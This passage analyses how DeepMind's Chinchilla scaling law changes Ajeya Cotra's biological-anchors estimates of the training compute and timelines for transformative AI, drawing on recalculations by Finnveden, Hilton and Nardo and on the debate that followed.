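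The second distribution is very wide, with about two thirds of its probability between 5 billion and 5 trillion data points. Its median at 1 trillion parameters is also low, slightly below even the 0.2 to 0.4 trillion tokens of the compute-optimal rule, although Cotra's exponent is close to the overfitting rule's.

A model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters is 300 times as large as one with 1 trillion. The median inputs then give

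10^11.2 × 300^0.8 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹³

or 15 trillion data points. A reader who cited the report in a later discussion gave its median as 22 trillion, which is close enough, since the median of a simulation needn't equal the result of putting in every median at once. Either way, the model would get less than one data point for every ten parameters. GPT-3 got 1.7 tokens per parameter.

### Two recalculations

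nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, shared the Chinchilla paper on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, and suggested that it had implications for the biological anchors. The first reply came from Jacob Hilton. Hilton noted that data now appeared to grow in proportion to N and not to N^0.8, and worked out the consequence for a transformative model 100,000 times as large as current ones. The old rule would have underestimated the growth in data by a factor of

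100,000^(1 − 0.8) = 10

With the model size fixed, training compute is proportional to data, so it would also be ten times higher. Hilton thought this would delay a forecast by a few years, to the extent that the forecaster relied on the neural-network anchors.

Finnveden made two changes in the Guesstimate copy. The first set the exponent to a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Finnveden halved the uncertainty because 1 is a more natural value than 0.8 and other evidence already pointed towards it. The second change raised the median data requirement for a 1-trillion-parameter model from 10^11.2 to 21.2 trillion, the figure in the Chinchilla paper's table for that size.

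The median estimate of training compute rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 300-fold. The 5th percentile rose by about 2 orders of magnitude and the 95th by about 3.5.

### Level and exponent

Most of the difference between a factor of 10 and a factor of 300 comes from the new starting level, which Hilton left out. The following breakdown applies Finnveden's median inputs to a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, though neither Finnveden nor Hilton made this breakdown. It omits the horizon length, which multiplies the old and new estimates equally.

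| Data rule | Data points at 1 trillion parameters | Growth to 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters | Data points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 300^0.8 = 96 | 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| 2022 | 2.12 × 10¹³ | 300^1 = 300 | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Increase | 134-fold | 3.1-fold | 420-fold |

The 420-fold increase is 2.6 orders of magnitude, close to Finnveden's simulated 2.5. On a logarithmic scale, the change in level accounts for about four fifths of the increase and the change in exponent for one fifth. The new total is about 180 times the 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3-1.7B's training set, and finding that much data is a separate problem.

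Hilton's calculation assumes that the old rule was right for models of current size and became wrong only for larger ones. The Chinchilla experiments contradict this, because they showed that models like GPT-3 and Gopher had been trained on far too little text. Hilton's factor of 100,000 is also too large for Cotra's central estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which is about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3. Over that range, changing the exponent multiplies the data by only 4.4.

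The exponent matters more the further a model is from 1 trillion parameters. The two changes together multiply the data requirement by 210 at 10¹³ parameters, the low end of Cotra's range, and by 1,300 at 10¹⁷ parameters. The largest models in the simulation already needed the most training compute, so the bigger increase in their data requirement helps to explain why the top of Finnveden's distribution moved further than the bottom.

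The estimate also depends on Finnveden's choice of 21.2 trillion tokens. The Chinchilla paper's fitted formula gives 94 trillion instead, with data growing as N^1.19. Extended to 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the formula gives 8 × 10¹⁶ data points, or 5,500 times the old figure. Finnveden's number is the better choice, because the paper's other methods and the later re-estimate of the formula's constants all support data and parameters growing at roughly the same rate. Still, Cotra's median model is nearly 20,000 times as large as the largest model in those experiments, so a small error in the exponent would cause a large error in the data estimate.

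### How low was the old estimate?

Since the level accounts for most of the increase, the size of the correction depends on the 160 billion data points that Finnveden started from. This number was arguably low even by 2020 standards.

Applied to GPT-3, the old median rule calls for 39 billion data points, about an eighth of the tokens OpenAI used. A forecaster who instead started from GPT-3's actual training run and scaled its data with the same exponent of 0.8 would have expected a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters to need 1.2 × 10¹⁴ data points. The Chinchilla law raises that estimate 55-fold. The remaining factor of about 8 in Finnveden's 420-fold increase corrects a prior whose median was already below the amount of data developers were using.

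Cotra's report contains a different starting level for the data requirement. Cotra illustrates the formula by estimating how much compute it would take to train a model that learns new video games as fast as a person does. The model has 3 billion parameters, runs at 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and has a horizon of 3,600 seconds. Cotra uses 1,700 × N^0.8 data points and arrives at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (The printed formula has 10¹¹ in place of N, but the printed total fits 3 billion parameters.) With a constant of 1,700, a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 6.8 trillion data points, 43 times Finnveden's starting median. From that level, the Chinchilla law raises the data requirement at 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters by a factor of just under 10.

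| Starting point | Old requirement at 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters | New requirement | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's actual data, only the exponent changed | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ | 4.4-fold |
| Constant of 1,700 from the video-game example | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ | 10-fold |
| GPT-3's actual data, level and exponent changed | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ | 55-fold |
| Finnveden's median inputs | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ | 420-fold |

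Cotra's published medians are not enough to determine which constant the model used. Dividing the short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP by 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and by 32 seconds gives about 3 × 10¹³ data points, within a factor of about two of Finnveden's version. The same calculation for the long horizon gives about 3 × 10¹⁴, within a factor of about two of the video-game version, and the medium horizon falls in between.

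Other evidence favours the lower level. Finnveden was copying the model's inputs, and the median of 22 trillion data points is much closer to 15 trillion than to 650 trillion. Elsewhere, Cotra assumes about one data point per parameter for a model with as many parameters as the mouse genome has bytes. At that size, the lower rule gives 0.7 data points per parameter and the constant of 1,700 gives nearly 30. Finnveden's increase is probably right for the report's own model, though it could easily have been an order of magnitude smaller, as the constant in the example shows.

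Counting tokens as data points introduces a smaller uncertainty. Cotra started the short-horizon range at one second because that was close to the shortest horizons in existing training. If text prediction has a horizon of one subjective second, each data point contains about three tokens, so 21.2 trillion tokens are about 7 trillion data points and the 420-fold increase falls to about 130-fold. If the horizon is one token, as Cotra suggested for learning to write grammatical and vaguely sensible English, each token is one data point and the increase remains 420-fold.

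### From text to longer tasks

The 21.2 trillion figure applies to models that learn to predict text, whereas the medium- and long-horizon anchors apply to models that learn from hours or years of activity. The exponent and the level don't transfer equally well from the first kind of model to the second.

Reinforcement learning experiments give some support for the exponent. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* reports that training compute in these experiments still follows a power law in model size, with an exponent similar to the one for language. The power law's multiplier, however, can vary greatly between training environments. Cotra's formula assumes this variation, with H as the multiplier, but it also means that a multiplier measured on text may be wrong for another kind of task, even after adjusting for the length of each data point.

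Measurements of the exponent in other fields are less reassuring. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* says that exponents in the scaling literature often differ widely and that many are probably wrong, even though world-class teams ran the experiments. It considers Chinchilla's value of 1 the most careful large-scale measurement for language. Problems like those behind the Kaplan exponent may also affect the results for images and other data.

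The 134-fold change in level, which makes up most of Finnveden's correction, is best supported for the short-horizon anchor. Nobody has measured how many data points per parameter a model needs when each data point is a year long. There is therefore no direct evidence that the right figure for such a task is 21, even if the old figure of 0.05 was doubtful.

### The reply that the prior was already wide

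Later in the 2022 thread, nostalgebraist said the new result mattered less for the biological anchors than it had first seemed, because Cotra's prior for the growth of data was broad and already gave substantial weight to linear growth or faster (page 39 of the report's second part).

In Finnveden's inputs, the prior for the exponent is a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. An exponent of 1 is one standard deviation above the mean, so the prior probability of linear or faster growth was about 16%. The amount of data required was more surprising. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, 21.2 trillion data points is 1.4 standard deviations above the old median, and the prior probability of a requirement at least that high was about 8%. Both results were within the range Cotra had allowed for.

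But the median can move even with a wide prior, which only means that some of the simulation's runs already had requirements as high as the new ones. In Finnveden's recalculation, the 5th percentile, the median and the 95th percentile all rose by at least two orders of magnitude. The wide prior is a more convincing reply to Hilton's calculation, which changes only the exponent and moves the median by one order of magnitude or less.

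*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* describes the combined distribution as giving non-negligible probability to anything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. A shift of 2.5 orders of magnitude is small compared with that range, so it changes the probabilities but rules out little that the original forecast allowed.

### The anchors that change and the ones that don't

Cotra used three other anchors. The genome anchor relies on the same data rule as the three neural-network anchors, but the lifetime and evolution anchors don't use a scaling law.

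The genome anchor assumes a model that uses as much computation to run as the others but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. It rests on the theory that evolution searched among compact genomes that code for large brains, and that researchers might be able to do something similar. Each data point lasts between 1 and 32 years. Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design such an architecture, because it would perform millions of operations per parameter, while ordinary networks perform at most about a hundred.

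In Finnveden's correction, the new level still raises the genome model's data requirement 134-fold, but the steeper exponent lowers it by a factor of about 4. The exponent has this effect because the genome model is much smaller than 1 trillion parameters, and the data requirement now falls faster as models get smaller. The old rule gives about 500 million data points and the new one about 16 billion, a 32-fold increase.

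The Chinchilla law does not change the lifetime and evolution anchors, because neither uses a parameter count or a data requirement. The lifetime anchor counts the computation in a human brain from birth to about age 32. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this to a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP because artificial systems tend to be less efficient than natural ones, and because systems trained with nearly 10²⁴ FLOP had not transformed the world. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, and got a median of about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

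The next table applies Finnveden's increase of 2.5 orders of magnitude to each neural-network anchor and the 32-fold increase to the genome anchor. The weights are the probabilities Cotra gave each anchor.

| Anchor | Weight | Original median (FLOP) | Median with the 2022 ratio (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | 15% | 10³¹ | 3 × 10³³ |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 10³⁵ |
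| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 10³⁷ |
| Long horizon | 20% | 10³⁸ | 3 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 10⁴¹ |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are much too low.

The data rule therefore affects 75% of the weight. The unaffected anchors do little to limit the shift in the overall median because they lie near the ends of the range. The lifetime anchor is below nearly everything else and the evolution anchor is above it, before and after the correction. The middle anchor, with a horizon of hours to days, takes the full correction. Astral Codex Ten notes that in the original forecast the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that using only the middle anchor would give almost the same answer.

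The corrected long-horizon median, for training a brain-sized network on year-long tasks, is also about a third of the evolution anchor, the computation that Cotra attributed to the whole of animal evolution. In the original report it was about a thousandth. This could mean that a transformative model is harder to build than Cotra thought, or equally that 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, 21 data points per parameter and a year per data point are too much to require together. Gradient-based training is supposed to be a far more efficient search than natural selection, so an estimate in which the two need nearly equal computation gives some reason to doubt at least one of those inputs.

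## Cotra's 2022 timeline update and the dispute over its direction

In August 2022, a few months after the Chinchilla paper appeared, Cotra published a revised forecast that moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. But Cotra listed the Chinchilla law among the reasons to expect it later. Several readers thought this was backwards, since developers who follow the law can train better models with the same compute.

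| | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which the probability reaches 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| Probability by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Median year | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| Probability by 2050 | 50% | 60% |
| Period in which the probability rises from 10% to 60% | 2032 to 2064 | 2026 to 2050 |

Cotra's 2022 figures were personal probabilities rather than results from rerunning the model, though the two had been close in 2020. Raising the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% multiplies the odds by 3.05. Cotra was therefore treating everything learned since 2020 as about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten later judged that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, so the revision as a whole went in the right direction.

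One commenter noticed that the new probability rises by almost 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 but by only 1 point a year in the following decade. Cotra replied that spending on training was growing fast because it was still low, and that by the 2040s or 2050s developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars and could not keep raising the amount so quickly.

### The updates Cotra judged stronger

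Cotra's largest update was to lower the bar for transformative AI. In 2020 Cotra had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 Cotra thought automating most of the work of machine-learning researchers and engineers would be enough. If people alone would need ten more years to develop an AI scientist, and this automation made the field ten times faster, the remaining work would take about one year. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them. A commenter objected that compute limits AI research at least as much as labour does, so automating the labour might not speed it up tenfold.

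The lower bar also changed the kind of training Cotra thought necessary. She had assumed long horizons in the 2020 report mostly because she expected that developers would have to train models to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She had since seen little evidence that such training had come to require less compute. But a model that speeds up AI research might not need this ability, because it could work on tasks similar to those it had seen in training. Programming suits this approach because there is a lot of code to learn from and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind it.

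Cotra therefore gave significant weight to an anchor called GPT-N, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of the brain. Its horizon is about one subjective second, compared with a median of 32 seconds for the original short-horizon anchor and 9 hours for the medium-horizon one. Developers could still add reinforcement learning, as long as it needed far less data than the original training.

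Two further updates concerned when a developer could afford the training run. The 2020 forecast had extended past trends in chip prices, algorithms and spending. Cotra now expected profitable AI products to attract more research money, which would speed up progress in hardware and software, and expected early AI systems to do some of the research. Cotra had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. The original figure was 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and corrections by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5 raised it almost tenfold. Cotra had projected that chip performance per dollar would double every two and a half years, so the combined correction equalled eight years of hardware progress.

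According to Finnveden's recalculation, the Chinchilla law raises the compute requirement of Cotra's neural-network anchors about 300-fold. The correction to compute per dollar offsets less than half of that increase on a logarithmic scale. Shortening the horizon from 32 seconds to 1 second cuts the requirement by another factor of 32, and the two changes together almost cancel the increase. Shortening it from the medium horizon of 9 hours to 1 second reduces the requirement by a factor of 32,000, about 100 times the increase from the Chinchilla law. Cotra's view that the reasons for an earlier date were much stronger is therefore plausible even if the Chinchilla law is given full weight as a reason for a later one.

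### The argument for a later date

Cotra reasoned that, since the 2020 report fixes the model's size in advance, a law that calls for more data at that size raises the requirement. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A transformative model needs the number of parameters that the brain comparison gives.
2. Its developers will train it compute-optimally.
3. Compute-optimal training of a model that size takes more data than the 2020 report assumed.
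4. Training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the model needs more compute.

The conclusion follows, and the third premise is well supported for language models. Most of the replies were about the other two.

Before Cotra's update, Daniel Kokotajlo had suggested in the thread on the Chinchilla paper that the result should shorten timelines, because developers could now reach any level of performance with less compute. In Cotra's model, Kokotajlo said, this meant lowering the estimate of how many parameters a transformative model needs. nostalgebraist agreed that the result should bring the real date closer, unless finding enough data became a practical problem, but thought it would make Cotra's model predict a later date. The model predicts when developers can train a network that takes about as much compute to run as a brain, which nostalgebraist called a "sufficiently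 expensive model". Making a network of that size more capable doesn't move the predicted date earlier, and if the improvement involves more training data, the date moves later.

### Whether a better method can raise the cost

One commenter on Cotra's update pointed out that developers can still train models on few tokens per parameter, as OpenAI trained GPT-3, and get the same models as before. If a brain-sized model trained that way would have been transformative, then a transformative model requires no more compute than it did before, and a more efficient training method can only reduce that amount.

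The logic is sound, because an extra option cannot raise the minimum compute needed to reach a fixed goal. But it assumes the forecaster was right about what the old recipe would achieve. Cotra had no direct evidence that a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would be transformative after training on 15 trillion data points, the amount implied by the 2020 median inputs. The estimate assumed this was enough data to train a network that size well, and the Chinchilla experiments suggest it isn't.

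Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, compared the losses that the formulas fitted in 2020 and 2022 predict for Cotra's median model. If each data point is a token, the 2020 formula predicts a loss of 1.04 and the 2022 formula 1.78, though the two numbers are not strictly comparable because the studies used different text. Nardo found that the 2022 formula predicts a higher loss across most combinations of large models and datasets, but did not treat this as evidence for longer timelines, because the 2020 formula has no irreducible loss and so must fail for large enough models. Still, anyone who had trusted the 2020 formula should now expect a higher loss from the old recipe.

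The 2022 formula also gives other combinations of model size and data that would match the old recipe's result. The first two rows below use Cotra's median model size with the old and new amounts of data. The third gives the model that reaches the same loss as the first with the least training compute.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute, 6ND (FLOP) | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
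| Brain-sized, 2020 data rule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 0.089 |
| Brain-sized, 2022 data rule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10³¹ | 0.020 |
| Same loss as the first row | 5.9 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 0.089 |

The third model has 500 times fewer parameters than the first and takes about a seventieth of the compute, or about a twelfth with the constants re-estimated in 2024. Training it would take less compute than Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, or about four times as much with the re-estimated constants. If predicting text is what matters, the old recipe would have taken far more compute to produce a model no better than one that developers can already train, or nearly can.

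But Cotra chose a brain-sized network for its ability to do what brains do, and text loss may be a poor measure of that ability. If so, the smaller model is not a substitute for the larger one. Nobody knows whether the old recipe's 15 trillion data points would be enough for the larger network to develop those abilities either.

A forecaster who is unsure which reading is right could average the two on a logarithmic scale, weighted by probability. If the size is necessary, the requirement rises by 2.6 orders of magnitude, from the first row to the second. If only the first model's loss is necessary, the requirement falls by 1.9 orders of magnitude. The average rises if the forecaster gives the first reading more than about 40% probability, or about 30% with the re-estimated constants.

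### Whether the brain fixes the parameter count

The first premise treats the brain's size as a guide to how large a capable network must be. Commenters replied that the trade-off between size and data is different for animals and AI models. For a developer, doubling the parameters takes as much training compute as doubling the tokens. An animal that needs twice as much experience must either take in information twice as fast or have a childhood twice as long, and it may well die before reproducing if its childhood is that long. A brain twice as large needs more food, which may be less of a disadvantage. If so, evolution would have favoured large brains that learn from little data, and a machine could match one with fewer parameters and more training.

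Rough numbers show how far the brain is from the Chinchilla ratio. Nardo assumed that a person takes in at most 100,000 words a day, at two tokens a word, which comes to about 3.7 billion tokens over 50 years. (The total printed in the post is several hundred times too low, as a commenter pointed out.) At 20 tokens per parameter, that is the right amount of text for a model with about 180 million parameters, while the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses.

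People also learn from what they see and do. One commenter on Cotra's update estimated a person's sensory input at about 10¹⁵ bits, or a million bits a second for a billion seconds. At 20 bits per token, that is 50 trillion tokens. A network with 10¹⁴ parameters would need 2,000 trillion under the Chinchilla law, 40 times as many. By this standard, the brain is badly undertrained even if every bit counts as training data.

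However, the brain may not follow the Chinchilla law. In a comment on Nardo's post, Jacob Cannell argued that the result should mainly make us less confident that such laws are general. People do better than language models on important language tasks after orders of magnitude less data, so we can't conclude from a law fitted to transformers trained on internet text that a brain is too large for its experience. This weakens the argument for a smaller model, and it weakens Cotra's argument just as much because the third premise applies the same law to a brain-sized network.

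Cannell also concluded that the language-model recipe could not scale to general intelligence, because it was far too inefficient with data. Inefficiency alone doesn't support that conclusion, since a developer can train a model on thousands of times as much text as a person will ever read. Whether that is enough depends on how much text exists and what a model can learn from it.

People may be able to learn from so little data because their brains are large. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach any given loss after fewer tokens. If brain size helps people in the same way, a smaller network with more training could match a person's existing skills but would learn new ones more slowly. In 2020 this would have been a strong reason for Cotra to keep the parameter count fixed. By 2022 Cotra thought the first transformative models probably wouldn't need to learn efficiently, and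 said that this lower bar reduced the required model size as well as the horizon. The 2022 update therefore weakened the case for fixing model size at the brain's, even though it relied on that fixed size to treat the Chinchilla law as a reason for longer timelines.

Another commenter argued that the fixed size is justified if the brain is trained roughly optimally. The brain would then be the right size for its abilities, and a scaling law that calls for more data at that size would raise the compute requirement. The condition is more plausible if evolution counts as part of the training, since people are not born as blank slates. On the same assumptions about words per day, Nardo estimates that two million years of human ancestry would provide 1.5 × 10¹⁴ tokens. But ancestors can pass on only what fits in the genome, about 750 million bytes, which is tiny compared with the brain's 10¹⁴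 synapses. Evolution may have produced a good balance between brain size and experience, given the food a brain needs and the time childhood takes, but that balance need not minimise training compute.

The first premise has a simpler defence. Cotra derived the parameter count without a scaling law, so someone who accepted the count before 2022 could still accept it. The exception is Cotra's allowance for human designs being less efficient than evolution's. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that more training can make a network perform considerably better without needing more compute to run. To the extent that the allowance reflected how poorly the networks of 2020 performed for their size, it should now be smaller.

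### Anchoring on data instead of parameters

Nardo pointed out that the same biological comparison gives the opposite answer when applied to data. Under the Chinchilla law, parameters grow more slowly and data grows more quickly. Forecasts of when models will have as many parameters as the brain has synapses therefore move later, while forecasts of when models will have learned from as much data as humans or their ancestors move earlier.

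Nardo fitted trends to 45 language models released between January 2018 and August 2022, then calculated how parameters and tokens would have grown under each law if their product had grown at the observed rate. Extending these trends gives a date for each anchor, which Nardo did not calculate. The table uses 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and the 1.5 × 10¹⁴ tokens of human ancestry.

| Trend | Yearly growth in parameters | Yearly growth in tokens | Parameter anchor reached | Data anchor reached |
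|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan law | 4.1-fold | 1.7-fold | 2027 | 2036 |
| Observed, 2018 to 2022 | 3.0-fold | 2.3-fold | 2030 | 2030 |
| Chinchilla law | 2.4-fold | 2.8-fold | 2033 | 2027 |

The change of law delays the parameter anchor by more than five years and brings the data anchor forward by more than eight. These dates illustrate the direction of the change and are not forecasts, since the trends ignore how much text exists. Nardo also simplifies Cotra's method by leaving out the compute requirement. A weakness of the data anchor is that a forecaster has to go back two million years to get one that was still ahead in 2022. The trend had passed the other amount of data Nardo considered, a single lifetime of words, before 2018, without the models matching a person.

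Past training practice is relevant to the premise that developers will train compute-optimally. Before 2022, developers used more data than the Kaplan law recommended but less than the Chinchilla law does. Nardo expected them to follow the Chinchilla law closely from then on, but many have since used far more data per parameter than it recommends.

Nardo also expected the new law to change which abilities arrive first. If data matters more than developers had thought, models should improve sooner on tasks with plentiful data. Nardo therefore expected earlier progress in elementary mathematics, where software can generate endless problems, than in high-school biology, where data is limited. The same reasoning favours Cotra's lower bar, since programming and machine learning have a large literature and a great deal of code. This worried Nardo because far less has been written about making AI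 safe than about making it more capable, so models might learn to do capabilities research before safety research.

### Progress that forecasters already expected

A more efficient training method brings a forecast forward only if it is more efficient than the forecaster expected. Jacob Hilton replied to Kokotajlo that the efficiency gain would have to equal several years of unexpected progress to cancel the delay from needing more data, and that it fell far short of that.

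Whether Hilton was right depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given result was expected to fall. Nardo calculated that Google could have matched PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, with a quarter of the compute by using a smaller model and more text. Cotra's 2020 forecast had the compute requirement halving roughly every two and a half years. At that rate a fourfold saving is five years of progress, so the Chinchilla law was a large surprise when it arrived less than two years after Cotra finished most of the report. At the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues later measured, the same saving is only 16 months of progress, which is less than a forecaster would have expected between the report and the law.

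Nardo also expected further gains, because the Chinchilla law makes data the bottleneck and people show that it is possible to learn from much less. The Kaplan law had instead called for more parameters, and the brain gives no reason to think that a network can manage with many fewer. Felix Hofstätter replied that a data shortage could just as easily lengthen timelines, because progress would then depend on new ideas, which are less predictable than growth in compute.

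Nardo answered with an analogy in which a friend runs the first half of a marathon in an hour and a half, and you learn that her shoelaces were untied. He argued that this should make you expect a faster finish, since she may stop to tie them. A commenter called Paradiddle objected that everyone knows how to tie a shoelace, whereas nobody yet knew how to make language models learn from as little data as people do, and research programmes can stall for years. Matt Goldenberg added that finding one large improvement shows that such improvements exist but also leaves one fewer to find.

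## Estimates that fix performance: benchmark extrapolation and measured compute savings

The Chinchilla law lowers estimates of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, because a better split between model size and training data reaches the same score with less compute. How much the estimate falls depends on how far the old split was from the best one, and the Kaplan paper supports two old splits that imply very different reductions.

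### Extrapolating benchmark scores

Lukas Finnveden, who also rebuilt Cotra's model, made an estimate of this kind in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). The GPT-3 paper had reported scores for eight models of different sizes on tests in 11 categories, including translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. Finnveden used these scores to estimate how much compute a larger model of the same type would need to get nearly everything right.

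Finnveden plotted the scores against each model's loss on unseen text, because plotting them against model size would have understated how much a larger model gains. OpenAI trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, which by the Kaplan law was far too much text for the small ones, so they did better than compute-optimal models of their size would have. Finnveden also rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as 0% and his estimate of the best achievable score as 100%, then averaged over categories so that the ten arithmetic tests didn't dominate.

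He fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves to these points, with the logarithm of the loss on the horizontal axis. He preferred the S-curves as a middle guess because improvement has to slow near the maximum. But the points so far looked quite straight, so he thought the S-curves were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic.

The method assumes that two models with the same loss get about the same scores, even if one is small and trained on a lot of data and the other is large and trained on little. Any fixed-performance estimate that switches to the Chinchilla law also depends on this assumption, since it replaces a large model with a smaller one at equal loss. Chinchilla's lead over the much larger Gopher gives this assumption some support.

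### Turning loss into compute

The Kaplan paper offered two ways to convert a loss into compute. One is the compute-optimal trend, in which model size grows with compute C as C^0.73. The other is a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens until it stops improving. The two curves contradict each other beyond about a trillion parameters.

Finnveden used the formula. The most likely explanation of the contradiction was that larger models learn more from each passage on the first pass, so they need fewer passes through the text. The number of passes can't fall below one, and once it reaches one, training should take 6ND FLOP. The best split is then the one that minimizes 6ND for a given loss. Under this rule D grows as N^0.74, so model size grows as C^0.57. Finnveden's forecast therefore already used a split much closer to the Chinchilla law's than the better-known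 exponent of 0.73 suggests.

He concluded that near-maximum scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would have cost around $1 billion in 2020. He thought it more likely than not that models would reach those scores with five to six orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, or 3 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, costing $100 billion to $1 trillion. Allowing for better software and possible data shortages, he was inclined to lower that estimate by about one order of magnitude.

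The conversion was rough. GPT-3 had used about six times the compute that the formula gives for its loss, and a different set of constants from the Kaplan paper would have raised the final estimates by a factor of two to five.

Near-maximum scores are also a lower bar than transformative AI. Finnveden expected a model with such scores to be more than good enough to automate customer service and much of the work of personal and research assistants, but probably not most of the economy. However, the scores approached their maximum at about the number of parameters Cotra had given as the median for a transformative model, and he took this as some evidence that the median was roughly right.

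### PaLM and the first attempts at a correction

In April 2022 Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. Finnveden added it to his graph in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022). Google hadn't reported a comparable loss, so he inferred one from the model's size and data using the Kaplan formula. PaLM was above the trend on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and below it on factual questions and completing passages. Its average was right on the trend. Finnveden found this slightly disappointing, since two years of better methods should have put PaLM above the trend.

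PaLM could not show which scaling law was right, because Google had divided its compute between model size and training data much as OpenAI had for GPT-3. As one commenter noted, models do improve along the Kaplan trend if developers train them that way, but another way of training them is better. Finnveden listed the Chinchilla result as a reason to distrust the graph and said the result should bring the benchmark milestones closer, but he had not worked out by how much.

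A commenter estimated the effect by overlaying two graphs from the Chinchilla paper and extending the lines by eye. This suggested that a model that took 10²⁷ FLOP under the Kaplan law would take only 10²⁵ under the Chinchilla law. Finnveden had just found an increase of about 2.5 orders of magnitude for Cotra's anchors, so the benchmark and anchor forecasts would end up more than four orders of magnitude further apart. The commenter took this as a reason to trust the benchmark method less, since it seemed to imply that the milestone would take only about ten times GPT-3's compute.

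Finnveden objected that the graph used the steep Kaplan trend, whereas his own extrapolation had already allowed for faster growth in data. He tried to correct the calculation but couldn't, because the losses in the Kaplan and Chinchilla papers aren't comparable. Only the Chinchilla formula includes a minimum loss, 1.69, and he could not tell which Chinchilla loss corresponded to which benchmark score.

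### The compute-equivalent gain

Judging both splits by a single loss formula avoids this problem. Researchers express the result as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improved method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If a model trained the old way with compute C performs as well as one trained the new way with C/4, the gain is 4. The gain can vary with C, so it must be given for a stated amount of compute.

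Ho and colleagues calculated it for the change from the Kaplan law to the Chinchilla law in an appendix to their study of algorithmic progress:

1. Choose a compute budget.
2. Find the split between parameters and tokens that is best under the Kaplan law, and the loss it reaches.
3. Find the smallest amount of compute that reaches the same loss under the Chinchilla law.
4. Divide the original budget by that amount.

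They found a gain of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about 4 at the scale of PaLM. They stopped at PaLM because Google had probably trained it before the new law was known, which is unlikely to be true of later models such as GPT-4.

For PaLM's actual parameter and token counts, the Chinchilla formula gives a loss 0.234 above the floor. Of this, 0.042 comes from the limited number of parameters and 0.192 from the limited amount of text. The formula implies that the same loss could be reached with the least compute by training a 35-billion-parameter model on 3.3 trillion tokens. This would take 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with PaLM's 2.5 × 10²⁴, a 3.6-fold saving that is close to the fourfold saving Nardo calculated. With the constants re-estimated in 2024, the saving is only 1.7-fold.

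These numbers are small for a model trained on so little data for its size, 1.4 tokens per parameter, because loss changes slowly near the best split between model size and training data. A developer can miss that split by a factor of ten and still use only a few times the necessary compute.

### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues went further in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which first appeared in November 2025 and which they revised in 2026. They treat the Chinchilla formula as the truth and the Kaplan split as a mistake, and derive the cost of the mistake at any scale. For the old split they use the Kaplan paper's compute-optimal trend:

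N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

Putting these into the Chinchilla formula gives the loss that a developer who followed the trend would get. On the best path, the compute needed for a loss L is 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5. Dividing C by that compute gives the gain:

M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,738 / C^0.2482 + 20.34 / C^0.0756)^6.512

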